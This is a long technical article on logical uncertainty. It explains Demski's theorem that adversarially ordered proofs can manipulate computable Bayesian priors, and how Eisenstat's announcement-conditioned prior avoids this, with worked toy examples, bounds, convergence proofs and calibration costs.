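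This argument assumes that a program can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A program can do this for Demski's prior, because a sentence has probability zero exactly when it is GLS-inconsistent with what the reasoner has learned. Not every computable prior has this property.

The troll can't tell which sentences will stay open forever, so in round n it takes the first n sentences that are still open and pushes each one's probability below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n, as long as the sentence stays open. A sentence that never closes is included in every round from some point on, so its probability never settles.

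Direct updates let the troll move any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Provability updates give it slightly less freedom. The method lowers P(x) only if the reasoner gives positive probability to PA refuting x, and raises it only if the reasoner gives positive probability to PA proving x. If the reasoner knows that x is undecidable, both probabilities are zero and the theorem does not apply. It doesn't apply to "PA is consistent" either, since GLS gives that sentence probability 1 from the start. But the troll can still manipulate beliefs about an open conjecture that might have a proof or a refutation.

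Demski found the result concerning but "not yet totally damning". He thought a reasoner that does not update on proofs by Bayes' rule would want to change itself. One that does is easier to troll, but he thought a reasoner might accept that if it expected to do better overall. He still hoped for a prior that would converge whenever the troll had less computing power than the reasoner, although he thought such a result unlikely.

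### Predicting the troll

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If someone shows us balls from a ball pit, our conclusions about the mix of colors should depend on whether they chose the balls at random. Similarly, a reasoner that expects a troll to show it apparent evidence against x might not need to change its belief in x much when that evidence arrives.

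In the odds formula, the nth theorem multiplies the odds of ◊x by a factor fₙ, the probability of □(x implies yₙ) given ◊x and everything the troll has already shown. A reasoner that predicts the theorem well has fₙ close to 1. The theorems together multiply the odds by f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …, so the predictions must also improve quickly to keep the odds from going to 0. If fₙ = 1 − 1/(n + 1), the factors approach 1, but the product after n theorems is 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0. If fₙ = 1 − 1/2^n, the odds never fall below 28 per cent of their starting value.

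In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that no computable GLS-coherent prior can predict that well if the troll eventually uses every theorem of PA as a y. By the chain rule, the product of the first n factors is the probability, given ◊x, that the troll's first n sentences are all provable. If the product stayed above some positive number, a random theory drawn from the prior would have a positive probability of containing ◊x and the statement, for each of the troll's sentences, that it is provable. Such a theory contains "x implies y" for every theorem y. If it also contains x, it contains every theorem of PA, so it is a completion of PA. But the completions have total probability zero under any computable prior, so the product goes to 0.

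Demski's sketch assumes that x has a positive probability of being true together with all of the troll's sentences. We can avoid that assumption by checking, for each sentence s, whether the random theory contains □(x implies s). Suppose the theory contains ◊x and, for each of the troll's sentences, the statement that it is provable. Then it contains □(x implies s) for every theorem s, but not for any refutable s, because PA can't prove both "x implies s" and "x implies not s" when ◊x is true. Each such theory therefore separates the theorems from the refutable sentences. The proof that the completions have total probability zero used only this kind of separation, so these theories also have total probability zero.

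As with direct updates, a single troll that puts "x implies" in front of each theorem in turn defeats every prior of this kind. Even if the troll's list comes from a simple, fast program, and the reasoner has far more computing power and a powerful sequence-prediction method built into its prior, the reasoner's predictions can't improve fast enough to stop the odds from falling to 0.

More computing power helps if the reasoner proves each theorem before the troll shows it, because the reasoner then has nothing left to update on. But if the reasoner changes the order of its own search to stay ahead, the troll still controls which theorems it learns and when. Speed also doesn't help when the reasoner's own theorem prover produces the bad order.

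Demski concludes that adding sequence prediction to the prior leaves three options:

- Make the prior uncomputable.
- Weaken the sequence prediction so that it does not converge to certainty about consistent patterns. The troll then keeps its power.
- Make the probabilities incoherent.

This conclusion concerns predictions that a sentence is provable. Predicting which sentence the troll will show next is much easier, because a short program can generate the troll's whole list. But this doesn't help a reasoner that conditions only on □(x implies y) and not on the fact that the troll chose this sentence.

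### Demski's retreat from Bayesian updates on proofs

In a later post, Demski questioned the assumptions that had led him to GLS. First, he no longer thought that his updates were truly naturalistic. The original argument was about what the reasoner should believe if its future self has a proof of s, but the reasoner instead conditions on □s, and its prior can allow for a future self that seems to have a proof of s although □s is false. A decision theory would therefore need a special connection between its theorem prover and its beliefs. Demski suggested that GLS might not be needed with such a connection.

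He also found a gap in the argument from reflective consistency. It had treated two kinds of endorsement as almost the same:

- Bayes-endorsement means that the future self's probabilities equal the current self's conditional probabilities given the evidence the future self will see.
- Plan-endorsement means that, if the current self supposes that its future self will have certain beliefs, it agrees with that future self about which plan is best.

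Plan-endorsement follows if the current self defers to its future self's probabilities, meaning that it would give A probability p if it learned only that its future self would give A probability p.

This kind of deference does not require Bayes-endorsement. Suppose the future self will see a proof and then do a long calculation that gives A probability 0.9 or 0.1. The current self can't do the calculation and considers the two outcomes equally likely. Given the proof alone, its probability for A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the calculation gives 0.9, the future self's probability differs from the current self's conditional probability of 0.5, so Bayes-endorsement fails. But given that the future self will arrive at 0.9, the current self also gives A probability 0.9 and agrees with the future self's plans.

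The two notions coincide when the current self knows exactly how its future self will respond to the evidence and trusts that response. In the ticket example, the reasoner can easily calculate in advance that adding the axiom gives A probability 3/8, so the conflict remains. But under logical uncertainty, the future self's calculations are often too long to predict. Reflective consistency then gives no general reason to require Bayesian updates on proofs, and without those updates the trolling theorem does not apply. Demski suggested that an updateless reasoner might use a very simple prior that does little more than defer in this way to a good method of logical updating.

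Later work on logical induction, which does not rely on Bayesian updates for proofs, gives this suggestion some support. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* reports that reasoners of this kind strongly trust their own reasoning process. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited result about whether an agent using a decision theory based on logical induction would keep its own way of making decisions.

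### Thin priors and updateless reasoning

An updateless reasoner needs a prior for judging its policies, even if it makes no Bayesian updates on proofs. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen calls the difficulty of finding one the problem of thin logical priors. While a reasoner is uncertain about a mathematical fact, it gives weight to worlds in which the fact is false. Once it learns the fact, it may give those worlds no weight, and its choices then reflect different priorities. A thin prior would contain only a fixed stock of logical facts, so thinking longer would not change how the reasoner weighs different worlds. It should also represent the consequences of different policies and let the reasoner use any calculations it carries out.

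An approximable prior such as Demski's original one does not meet the first requirement, because its estimates change whenever the search finds a new contradiction. Benson-Tilsen describes the same problem for universal inductors, a relative of logical induction that assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. At first, a universal inductor gives a remote binary digit a probability of about 1/2. After more computing time, the probability is close to 0 or 1, although nobody has conditioned on the digit. There is then no way to determine what probabilities the later inductor would have assigned if the digit had been different. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a decision theory that fails because it is updateless only about which logical theory it is in, not about the results of computations.

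A computable propositional prior meets the first requirement, since computing its values more accurately adds no facts about arithmetic. Benson-Tilsen first suggests that a thin prior could take a similar form, as a probability distribution, perhaps computable, over infinite sequences of answers, perhaps limited to propositionally consistent ones. If such a prior is weakly non-dogmatic and the reasoner conditions directly on theorems, the trolling theorem applies. Benson-Tilsen also allows a more general form, a rule that gives the reasoner's best guess about the world for each possible set of computed results. The theorem does not cover all such rules, because the guesses need not come from conditioning a single distribution.

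*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) objects that an updateless reasoner may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. A reasoner with a computable propositional prior cannot avoid some error of this kind, because the prior gives the completions of PA a total weight of zero. Whether the error leads to a bad policy depends on the decisions the reasoner faces. A less demanding option is to update on the results of calculations and remain updateless only about observations. This gives up the gain in Slepnev's example, but the loss may not matter much if such cases are rare.

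The May 2026 version of LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* acknowledges that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn". The approach it describes allows some changes to the original probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Slepnev's argument would also apply to these changes, unless the earlier self would have endorsed them.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results on when expected utility maximizers, including several updateless kinds, keep their properties over time. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that one kind of updateless agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, but the proof assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience. Those assumptions exclude the computable reasoners that a troll can manipulate. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries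 to replace omniscience with a weaker condition on how the agent learns.

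## The Eisenstat prior: updating on what is announced next

A reasoner that conditions on "PA proves s" learns that a proof exists, but it ignores when it heard about the proof. Demski's 2016 posts left open whether information of this kind could protect a Bayesian reasoner from trolls. Sam Eisenstat found that it can, if the reasoner has a prior over the order in which sentences arrive. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, which Demski posted in January 2018 and based largely on Eisenstat's notes, shows that no order of theorems can troll such a reasoner and that its probabilities always converge.

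### The construction

The Eisenstat prior starts from a computable sampling weight μ that is positive for every sentence and sums to 1 over all sentences. A random process then builds an infinite sequence of sentences. It draws sentences according to μ and discards any that are inconsistent with those already in the sequence, as Demski described in 2012, but it checks consistency only by truth tables. This weaker check lets through some sentences that contradict earlier ones, though the sequence never contains both a sentence and its negation. As before, P(s) is the probability that s appears anywhere in the sequence.

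The earlier proof that the Demski process settles every sentence relied on only one fact about consistency, that at least one of s and "not s" can be added to any consistent set without making it inconsistent. Propositional consistency has this property too, so with probability 1 the sequence contains exactly one of s and "not s" for every s, and P is propositionally coherent.

Eisenstat's other change was to give the order of the sequence a meaning. The reasoner treats the nth sentence, Sₙ, as the nth one it will hear from a theorem prover, or from nature more generally. If it first hears t, it conditions on S₁ = t, which is a stronger condition than t appearing somewhere in the sequence. If it then hears u, it also conditions on S₂ = u. Demski, whose process had produced ordered sequences since 2012, asked why he hadn't thought of this himself.

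In the toy case used for the Demski prior, A, "not A", B and "not B" each have weight 1/4, and all other sentences have negligible weight. The probability that the sequence begins with A and then B is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, because after A the process rejects "not A", and B has a third of the remaining weight. (A keeps its share because a sentence may appear more than once.) In general, to find the probability of an opening list, we divide each sentence's weight by the total weight of the sentences that the check still allows at that point, and multiply the results.

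Once t is in first place, the process continues as if t had been on its list from the start. Conditioning on S₁ = t therefore gives the same probabilities as adding t to the axioms and running the process again. These two operations gave different answers with direct updates, which was the two-update problem, but they agree with announcement updates. The reasoner that bought a 35-cent ticket on A after adding "A implies B" as an axiom was acting against its earlier conditional probabilities. A reasoner with the Eisenstat prior can buy the same ticket after hearing the same sentence, and the purchase is consistent with its earlier conditional probabilities.

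### Computing the probabilities

To compute P(s), it helps to count the draws that the process discards as well as those it keeps. Sooner or later s itself comes up. If s is consistent with the list at that point, the process keeps it. If it is inconsistent, the list already implies "not s", and s will never appear. P(s) is therefore the probability that the process keeps s the first time it draws it. A program can find this number to within any ε:

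1. Choose a number of draws N so large that N draws miss s with probability below ε/2. The probability of missing it is (1 − μ(s))^N.
2. Choose a finite stock of sentences whose total weight is so close to 1 that N draws include a sentence outside the stock with probability below ε/2.
3. Go through every possible run of N draws from the stock, use truth tables to find which sentences the process keeps, and add up the probabilities of the runs in which it keeps s.

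If μ(s) is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, 459 draws are enough, and the sentences outside the stock must have a total weight below about 0.00002. To find the probability of s after some announcements, the program starts every run with the announced sentences on the list. A similar calculation gives the joint probability of statements such as "the third announcement is t, and s appears somewhere".

Demski's version of the calculation lists the ways in which s can become true and the ways in which it can become false. It should stop once the probability that these lists leave out is below ε. (The wording of the post has the sum of the two lists fall below ε, which must be a slip.)

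A stock of only 1,000 sentences would give 10^1,377 runs, too many to go through, but a program can sample them at random, as the approximation of the Demski prior does. Undetected contradictions cause no error here, because the truth-table check always finishes with the right answer.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* singles out another requirement, a known time by which the process has almost certainly drawn s or "not s". The Demski prior meets this requirement, since its sentences also have fixed weights, but running its process would take a halting oracle. The Eisenstat prior meets the requirement too, and a program can carry out its check.

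### One sentence, two updates

Suppose the reasoner's first announcement in the toy case is "A implies B". The process then continues with this sentence on its list, just as the Demski process did when the sentence was an axiom, so P(A) is again 3/8. The direct update, which conditions on "A implies B" appearing somewhere in the sequence, gives 1/3.

Both answers follow from Bayes' rule, applied to different evidence. Let w be the small weight of the sentence "A implies B":

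| Case | Probability at the start | Probability that "A implies B" appears somewhere | Probability that "A implies B" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5w |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B and not A | 1/4 | 1 | w |
| neither | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5w |

The last column gives two of the cases a higher probability because, in a sequence that begins with the implication, one further sentence can settle each of them. If A comes next, B must also hold, and if "not B" comes next, "not A" must also hold. Neither B nor "not A" implies the other, so "B and not A" cannot be settled in this way.

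*Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) describes Eisenstat's method as the usual Bayesian treatment of selected evidence, in which one updates on having observed a fact at a certain time. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Someone who conditions only on there being a goat behind door 3 gives doors 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each. But the host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, whereas he can open either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses between them at random, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so door 2 has probability 2/3.

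The difference between 3/8 and 1/3 is small, but it grows with the number of announcements.

### Bounds that no announcement can break

Call a sentence open if neither it nor its negation follows by truth tables from the announcements so far. If s is open, the next draw is s with probability μ(s), and the process keeps it. The same is true of "not s". Since the probabilities of s and "not s" add up to 1,

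μ(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ 1 − μ(not s).

The argument holds however many sentences the reasoner has heard and whoever chose them. If s and "not s" both have weight 0.01, the probability of s stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until an announcement settles s. Ten implications took the coin-flip prior from even odds to 1:1,024, but here no number of implications can take the odds below 1:99. Each open sentence has its own fixed bounds that the troll cannot push its probability past, so the prior is untrollable.

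The bounds also cover theorems that nobody has proved yet. Before its proof arrives, such a theorem s has probability at least 0.01, so the reasoner's log-loss on s is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Under direct updates, a troll can make this loss as large as they like.

A larger toy case shows how the bound works against the troll's usual method. Let A and "not A" have weight 1/8 each. Spread a weight of 3/8 over an infinite list of units B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and another 3/8 over their negations. The troll announces "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on. After these announcements, the only single draws that can rule out A are "not A" and the negations of the Bs, with a total weight of at most 1/8 + 3/8. We can look at the first draw that is either A or one of these sentences. It is A with probability at least

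(1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8 + 3/8) = 1/5,

and in that case nothing on the list contradicts A and the process keeps it. P(A) therefore never falls below 1/5.

The exact values depend on how the weight is spread over the Bs. Suppose B₁ and its negation have weight 3/16 each, B₂ and its negation half as much, and so on:

| Implications heard | P(A), direct update | P(A), announcement update |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
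| 1 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.231 |
| limit | 0 | 0.231 |

The direct update treats A and the Bs as independent coins, so each implication halves the odds. With an announcement update on the first implication, the process draws A first among A, "not A", B₁ and "not B₁" with probability 1/5. It draws B₁ first with probability 3/10, and then A and "not A" are equally likely, so P(A) = 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. A similar calculation for the whole list gives a limit of (ln 4)/6, or about 0.231. This is above 1/5 because the process sometimes draws a B before its negation, after which that negation can no longer rule out A.

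The later implications have little effect because they concern sentences with tiny weights. For example, "A implies B₁₀" lowers P(A) only in runs where "not B₁₀" comes up before A, and A has several hundred times the weight of "not B₁₀".

The lower bound has a predecessor in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, where Hahn lists properties that participants in a December 2013 MIRI workshop wanted from a prior. One was that a sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to 0, so that no statement that might turn out to be true starts with a negligible probability. Hahn notes that Demski's process has this property. But conditioning directly on new axioms can destroy it, as the middle column of the table shows. Announcement updates preserve it because each one produces a prior of the same kind, which still draws from μ but has a longer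 starting list.

### Convergence

The probability of s also converges, but proving this requires a further argument, since the bounds alone would allow it to swing forever between, say, 0.2 and 0.8. Demski's post contains one version of the argument, and the proof below adapts a cleaner version from a reader's comment on the post.

Take an open sentence s and a margin ε, and choose a finite set Φ of sentences that contains s and has so much weight that the sentences outside it have a total weight below ε × μ(s). Now run the process from any list of announcements and wait until it draws either s or a sentence outside Φ. With b for the weight outside Φ, the sentence outside Φ comes first with probability

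b/(μ(s) + b) < b/μ(s) < ε.

Suppose μ(s) is 0.01 and ε is 0.05. If the weight outside Φ is below 0.0005, the process draws s before anything outside Φ in all but a fraction ε of the runs.

In those runs, only sentences in Φ can influence whether the process keeps s. If Φ has k sentences, there are at most 2^k ways to assign them truth values, and the announcements so far rule out some of these combinations. The remaining combinations alone determine which draws the process keeps. A new announcement can rule out more combinations but never bring one back. Since there are finitely many, the set of remaining combinations eventually stops changing.

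If the process receives the same random draws at any two moments after that time, it decides s the same way at both unless it draws a sentence outside Φ first. The two probabilities of s therefore differ by less than ε. Since this holds for every ε, the probability of s converges. If an announcement settles s, the probability of s stays at 0 or 1 from then on, so it also converges.

In the larger toy case, A has weight 1/8. The Bs after the tenth and their negations have a total weight of about 0.0007, which is less than 0.01 × 1/8. Once the reasoner has heard the first ten implications, no number of further implications from the list can change P(A) by as much as 0.01.

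Demski's version builds Φ from sentences that the announcements will never decide, and it needs a separate argument that sentences outside Φ rarely interfere. Choosing Φ by weight alone reduces that argument to a one-line calculation, which holds whatever the reasoner has already heard.

### The limit and the order of the announcements

After finitely many announcements, their order makes no difference, because the process starts from a list of the same sentences either way and the truth-table check does not depend on their order.

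The limiting probability of s under an infinite sequence of announcements does not depend on their order either. Suppose two provers announce the same sentences in different orders. If one prover's announcements rule out a combination of truth values for the sentences in Φ, finitely many of them are enough to do so, and the other prover eventually makes those announcements too. Both provers therefore eventually rule out exactly the same combinations, and the resulting probabilities for s then differ by less than ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two limits are equal.

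Hahn's 2013 list contains a similar wish. The mathematician considers only a finite set of sentences at any time, and the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which the mathematician adds sentences. This wish concerned the range of sentences under consideration, whereas a troll controls the arrival of proofs.

The two provers lead the reasoner to the same limit as long as their announcements have the same consequences by truth tables, even if they announce different sentences. For example, a prover that announces only the infinite list of axioms from which every theorem of PA follows by truth tables leads the reasoner to the same limit as one that announces every theorem.

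Suppose every theorem of PA is eventually announced. Each theorem has probability 1 from its announcement onwards, so it has probability 1 in the limit, and each refutable sentence has probability 0. If PA proves that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) once that implication is announced. The sum rule P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) holds at every stage, so it also holds in the limit. The limit is therefore fully coherent, although the reasoner checks only truth tables.

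This fully coherent prior is the Demski prior with PA as its starting axioms. With all theorems on the list, the process rejects a sentence exactly when PA refutes its conjunction with the sentences kept so far, because the negation of that conjunction is then a theorem, and this is the same rule the Demski process uses. So the Eisenstat prior with announcement updates is another way to approximate the Demski prior. Its advantage over the earlier approximation is that at every stage the reasoner has a propositionally coherent prior with computable values and moves to the next stage by Bayes' rule.

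The limit is still uncomputable, as every fully coherent prior must be. This is consistent with the convergence proof, which shows that the announcements eventually stop ruling out combinations but gives no way to recognise when they have stopped.

Sawin and Demski's 2013 result does not apply to this limit, because it covers only limits that are certain of every true Π1 sentence. The bounds carry over to the limit here, so every sentence s that PA does not refute has a limiting probability of at least μ(s), and no true sentence ends up with probability 0. "PA is inconsistent" also keeps a positive probability, so the limit is not certain of "PA is consistent", which is a true Π1 sentence.

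### Which change stops the troll

The Eisenstat prior differs from the Demski prior in its consistency check and in its update. The change in update defeats the troll, and the weaker check plays no part in this. A reasoner could use the Eisenstat prior's μ, random process and truth-table check, but respond to a proof of t by conditioning on t appearing somewhere in the sequence. Its prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives every theorem t a probability of at least μ(t), so it is weakly non-dogmatic. Conditioning on the appearance of t is a direct update. All four premises of the trolling theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* therefore hold, and a troll can drive this reasoner's beliefs wherever the troll likes.

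The four combinations of check and update compare as follows, where the top row starts from PA's axioms:

| Consistency check | Direct update on theorems | Announcement update on theorems |
|---|---|---|
| relative to PA | not computable, untrollable | not computable, untrollable |
| truth tables only | computable, trollable | computable, untrollable |

In the top row, theorems have no effect on the reasoner's beliefs under either update, because every theorem already has probability 1 and adding one to the list does not cause the process to reject anything new. The bottom row uses the weaker check, which makes the prior computable. There the choice of update matters, because only the announcement update prevents trolling.

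In the larger toy case, the direct update loses the lower bound. At the start, A is the first sentence of the sequence with probability 1/8. The reasoner then conditions on the appearance of ten sentences of the form "A implies Bᵢ". Only about 1 in 1,024 of the sequences that begin with A survive, because all ten Bs must be true in them. All the sequences that begin with "not A" survive, because "not A" makes the ten implications true. The probability that A comes first is now far below its weight of 1/8. With the announcement update, the ten implications are already on the list when the process next draws. It still draws A with probability at least 1/8, and the ten Bs then follow.

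The same difference appears in the odds. Under a direct update, each implication has probability 1/2 if A is true and 1 if A is false, so it counts two to one against A. Under an announcement update, a given implication is very unlikely to come next whether or not A is true, because the reasoner expects to hear something else. In the four-sentence case, "A implies B" comes first with probability 0.75w if A is true and 1.25w if A is false, a ratio of 0.6.

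In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski considered reasoners that try to keep the odds away from 0 by predicting the troll's theorems. Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't try to predict them. It gives each announcement a probability based on its weight in μ, so its log-loss on the announcements grows without limit, but at nearly the same rate whether s is true or false. In the larger toy case, the first three implications multiply the odds of A by 0.54, 0.74 and 0.87, and the product of all the factors is 0.30. In general, the odds of an open sentence s can never fall below μ(s) to 1 − μ(s), so the product of the factors can't go to 0.

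The completions of PA still have total weight zero, as they do under every computable prior. As n grows, the probability that s appears in the sequence and the reasoner hears exactly these n theorems announced goes to 0. The probability that "not s" appears and the reasoner hears them also goes to 0. Under direct updates, the first probability can shrink while the second stays at P(not s), and the troll depends on that imbalance.

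### Whether nature has to draw from μ

The bounds, convergence and order-independence hold whether or not the announcements are random draws from μ, which describes only what the reasoner expects. They therefore apply to announcements from a theorem prover or a troll, neither of which samples from μ. The only requirement is that truth tables do not show the sequence of announcements to be contradictory, and a sequence of theorems always meets this condition if PA is consistent.

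The proofs cover every sequence, which matters because the martingale convergence theorem leaves out cases to which the prior gives probability zero. Eisenstat's reasoner is certain that each sentence or its negation will eventually be announced. If that happens, convergence is trivial, since every probability ends at 0 or 1. But a prover that announces only theorems of PA never announces an undecidable sentence or its negation. The reasoner gives such a prover probability zero, so convergence in this case needs a separate proof.

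The reasoner's expectations can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose that s and "not s" together have weight 0.01. The reasoner then gives a probability of at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, to 1,000 announcements going by without either of them. If this happens anyway, it still gives a probability of at least 0.01 to hearing one of the two next, and doesn't conclude that someone is withholding s. It also keeps expecting ordinary draws from μ after a troll has shown it only implications of one kind. This rigidity keeps the bounds in place, since a reasoner that came to expect never to hear s could let the probability of s fall below μ(s).

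*Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* raises another objection in an imaginary dialogue. A sceptic suspects that anyone who dislikes the result of conditioning on a fact can introduce a new event, such as "I observed the fact", and get whatever answer they want. The orthodox Bayesian replies that the scenario determines the probabilities. In the Monty Hall problem, the host's rule for opening doors is part of the game, so nobody can get a different answer without changing the game.

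That reply is less convincing for mathematical sentences, because the rules of the game don't fix μ. In the four-sentence case, the reasoner gives A probability 3/8 after hearing "A implies B" because all four sentences have equal weight. If A and "not A" have weight 1/8 each, and B and "not B" have weight 3/8 each, the same announcement gives A probability 5/16. Swapping the weights gives 7/16. Other weights can give any value between 1/4 and 1/2, while the direct update always gives 1/3. Untrollability holds for every choice of μ, but the probabilities depend on μ, and so does the limit for undecidable sentences.

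The reasoner must trust the announcer, because the prior does not allow for false announcements. An announced sentence has probability 1 from then on, since by definition it appears in the sequence. If a dishonest announcer claims that there is a prime between 24 and 28, the reasoner accepts the claim because a truth-table check does not rule it out. The bounds for sentences that are still open continue to hold and the probabilities still converge, but the limit is not coherent with PA. If the announcer later adds the claim's negation, the reasoner has to condition on an event of probability zero, and the update is undefined.

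## What the weaker consistency check costs in calibration

A reasoner with the Eisenstat prior becomes fully coherent in the limit, once it has heard every theorem of PA. But people want a probability for a conjecture before anyone has a proof, and at that stage the reasoner's probabilities can be wrong. It checks only truth tables, so it gives weight to contradictory cases. The bounds on most sentences are loose, so its belief in them can swing widely before settling. It also doesn't learn patterns from the sentences it hears, and a perfect consistency check would not change that.

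### Weight on contradictory cases

In the toy case where A, "not A", B and "not B" have weight 1/4 each, suppose PA proves "A implies B" but nobody has announced it. The reasoner gives probability 1/4 to A being true and B false, so it would pay up to 25 cents for a worthless ticket that pays a dollar in that case. The misplaced weight also distorts its probabilities for A and B, which are 1/2 each, while the Demski prior with the implication as an axiom gives them 3/8 and 5/8. With infinitely many unannounced implications, as in the larger toy case, the reasoner gives A probability 0.5 instead of 0.231.

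The reasoner also misses obvious logical connections. Suppose the only sentences with noticeable weight are "for all x, x = x", its versions with other variables, and their negations, and each sentence has the same weight as its negation. After hearing "for all x, x = x", the reasoner still gives "for all y, y = y" probability 0.5. Ten such sentences have 1,024 combinations of truth values, only one of which is consistent, so the reasoner puts 1,023/1,024 of its probability on contradictory combinations.

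The check could easily avoid this particular error by treating sentences that differ only in the names of their variables as the same unit. It would still finish every time and never reject both a sentence and its negation. But no such repair removes the general problem, because the completions of PA have total weight zero under every computable prior, so the sequences of answers that contradict PA somewhere always have total weight 1. On any fixed finite set of sentences, the weight of the contradictory combinations goes to zero as the theorems arrive, but at every stage the reasoner is certain that at least one theorem it has not yet heard is false.

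*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a prior of this kind as lacking even "a single correct hypothesis" and attributes the prior's pathological behavior as it learns more true mathematics to that lack. The Eisenstat prior avoids one such pathology, trollability, without having a correct hypothesis. The Eisenstat prior's probabilities are also better constrained than those of some approximations to a coherent prior. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that such an approximation may give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof.

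### Unbounded log-loss

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski recalls hearing of a theorem that "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell", meaning that a computable prior must suffer arbitrarily large log-loss on mathematics. For direct updates, the proof takes only a few lines. List the theorems of PA as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and ask the reasoner for the probability of each one just before showing it. The penalty for the nth theorem is

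−log₂ P(tₙ given t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

By the chain rule, which *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* uses in a similar way, the first n penalties add up to

−log₂ P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ).

As n grows, this joint probability falls towards the total weight of the completions of PA, which is zero. Once it is below 2^−100, the reasoner has lost more than 100 bits, and the loss keeps growing without bound. This holds for every computable, propositionally coherent prior and every order of the theorems.

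The chain rule does not give the same sum for announcement updates, because the reasoner conditions on more than the truth of each theorem. The total loss is still unbounded. To see why, suppose it were bounded. Then the probabilities the reasoner gives to each next theorem being false would have a finite sum, so after some number N of announcements, the remaining probabilities would add up to less than 0.1.

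We fix an infinite string of random draws and run the process on it, starting from the first N theorems. If the resulting collection of sentences contains the next theorem, then adding that theorem to the starting list and repeating the same draws gives the same collection. This is because the kept sentences are all consistent with the theorem, and the rejected ones are still inconsistent with the kept ones. So with probability above 0.9, the collection stays the same as we add the remaining theorems one by one. It must then contain every theorem, which makes it a completion of PA. The prior after N announcements would therefore give the completions a total weight above 0.9. But that prior is computable, so it gives them zero weight.

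Total loss can grow without bound while the average stays small. If the loss on the nth theorem were 1/n bits, the total would grow forever, but it would be only about 14 bits after the first million theorems. The Eisenstat prior can do much worse on simple sequences. In the example with renamed variables, it loses one bit on each new version, so it loses a thousand bits on a thousand versions. A computable prior that learned the pattern could keep its total loss on those sentences bounded. The log-loss theorem therefore explains why some loss is unavoidable, but not why the Eisenstat prior keeps losing a bit on each renamed version.

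### Swings within the bounds

The probability of an open sentence s stays between its weight μ(s) and 1 − μ(not s). The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have weight 0.01 or more. In Hahn's note on the 2013 workshop, a sentence of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ. If length is measured in bits, a 40-bit sentence has a weight of about one in a trillion, so its probability can take almost any value within the bounds.

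This is why a reader of Demski's illustrated presentation counted bounded swings as a weaker form of trollability. For any ε > 0, only finitely many sentences have a guarantee that their probabilities won't swing between ε and 1 − ε. The reader found this especially unsatisfying because arithmetic has infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the instances of an induction argument. The weights provide the guarantee for only a few members of each family, with no mathematical reason for the selection.

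Another reader asked whether this made the probability of an unproved sentence arbitrary. The reply was that the probability still comes from a distribution over propositionally consistent cases, and that it converges, so it cannot swing forever.

A toy model gives an idea of how many swings can happen first. Let A and "not A" have weight one millionth each. Suppose the troll has a supply of theorems B that the reasoner strongly disbelieves, because "not B" has noticeable weight and B has almost none. Suppose it also has a supply of refutable sentences C that the reasoner strongly believes, for the corresponding reason. After the announcement "A implies B", drawing "not B" rules out A. After "C implies A", drawing C forces A. The first draw that settles A either way decides its truth value, so P(A) is the weight of the draws in favor of A divided by the weight of all the draws that would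 settle it:

| Latest announcements | Weight for A (millionths) | Weight against A (millionths) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "A implies B", for Bs whose negations weigh 98 millionths | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| those Bs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "C implies A", for Cs that weigh 98 millionths | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| the negations of those Cs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Announcing the Bs brings P(A) back to 0.5, but the process can then never again keep their negations, so the troll can't reuse them. Each push to 0.01 or 0.99 permanently uses up 98 millionths of the total weight, and the troll runs out after about 10,200 pushes. The troll would get only one push if A and "not A" had weight 0.01 each, and about ten billion if they each had weight one in a trillion.

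The model assumes that the troll can find enough theorems that the reasoner disbelieves so strongly, which may not be true. Even so, the reply about convergence is of little practical help. The swings must end, but a typical sentence may go through a great many of them, and the reasoner has no general procedure for recognizing that the last one is over.

### Patterns the reasoner does not learn

The reasoner can't infer a hidden rule from examples because it expects draws from μ no matter what it has heard. Demski criticizes this in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, writing that "Sam's prior is dumb". The reasoner assumes that if a law makes everything fit a pattern, someone will eventually announce the law.

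In the larger toy case, for example, learning that Goldbach's conjecture implies a particular instance lowers the conjecture's probability from 0.5 to 0.35. Learning that the instance is true returns it to 0.5. After a thousand true instances, each with its implication, the conjecture and the next instance both still have probability 0.5.

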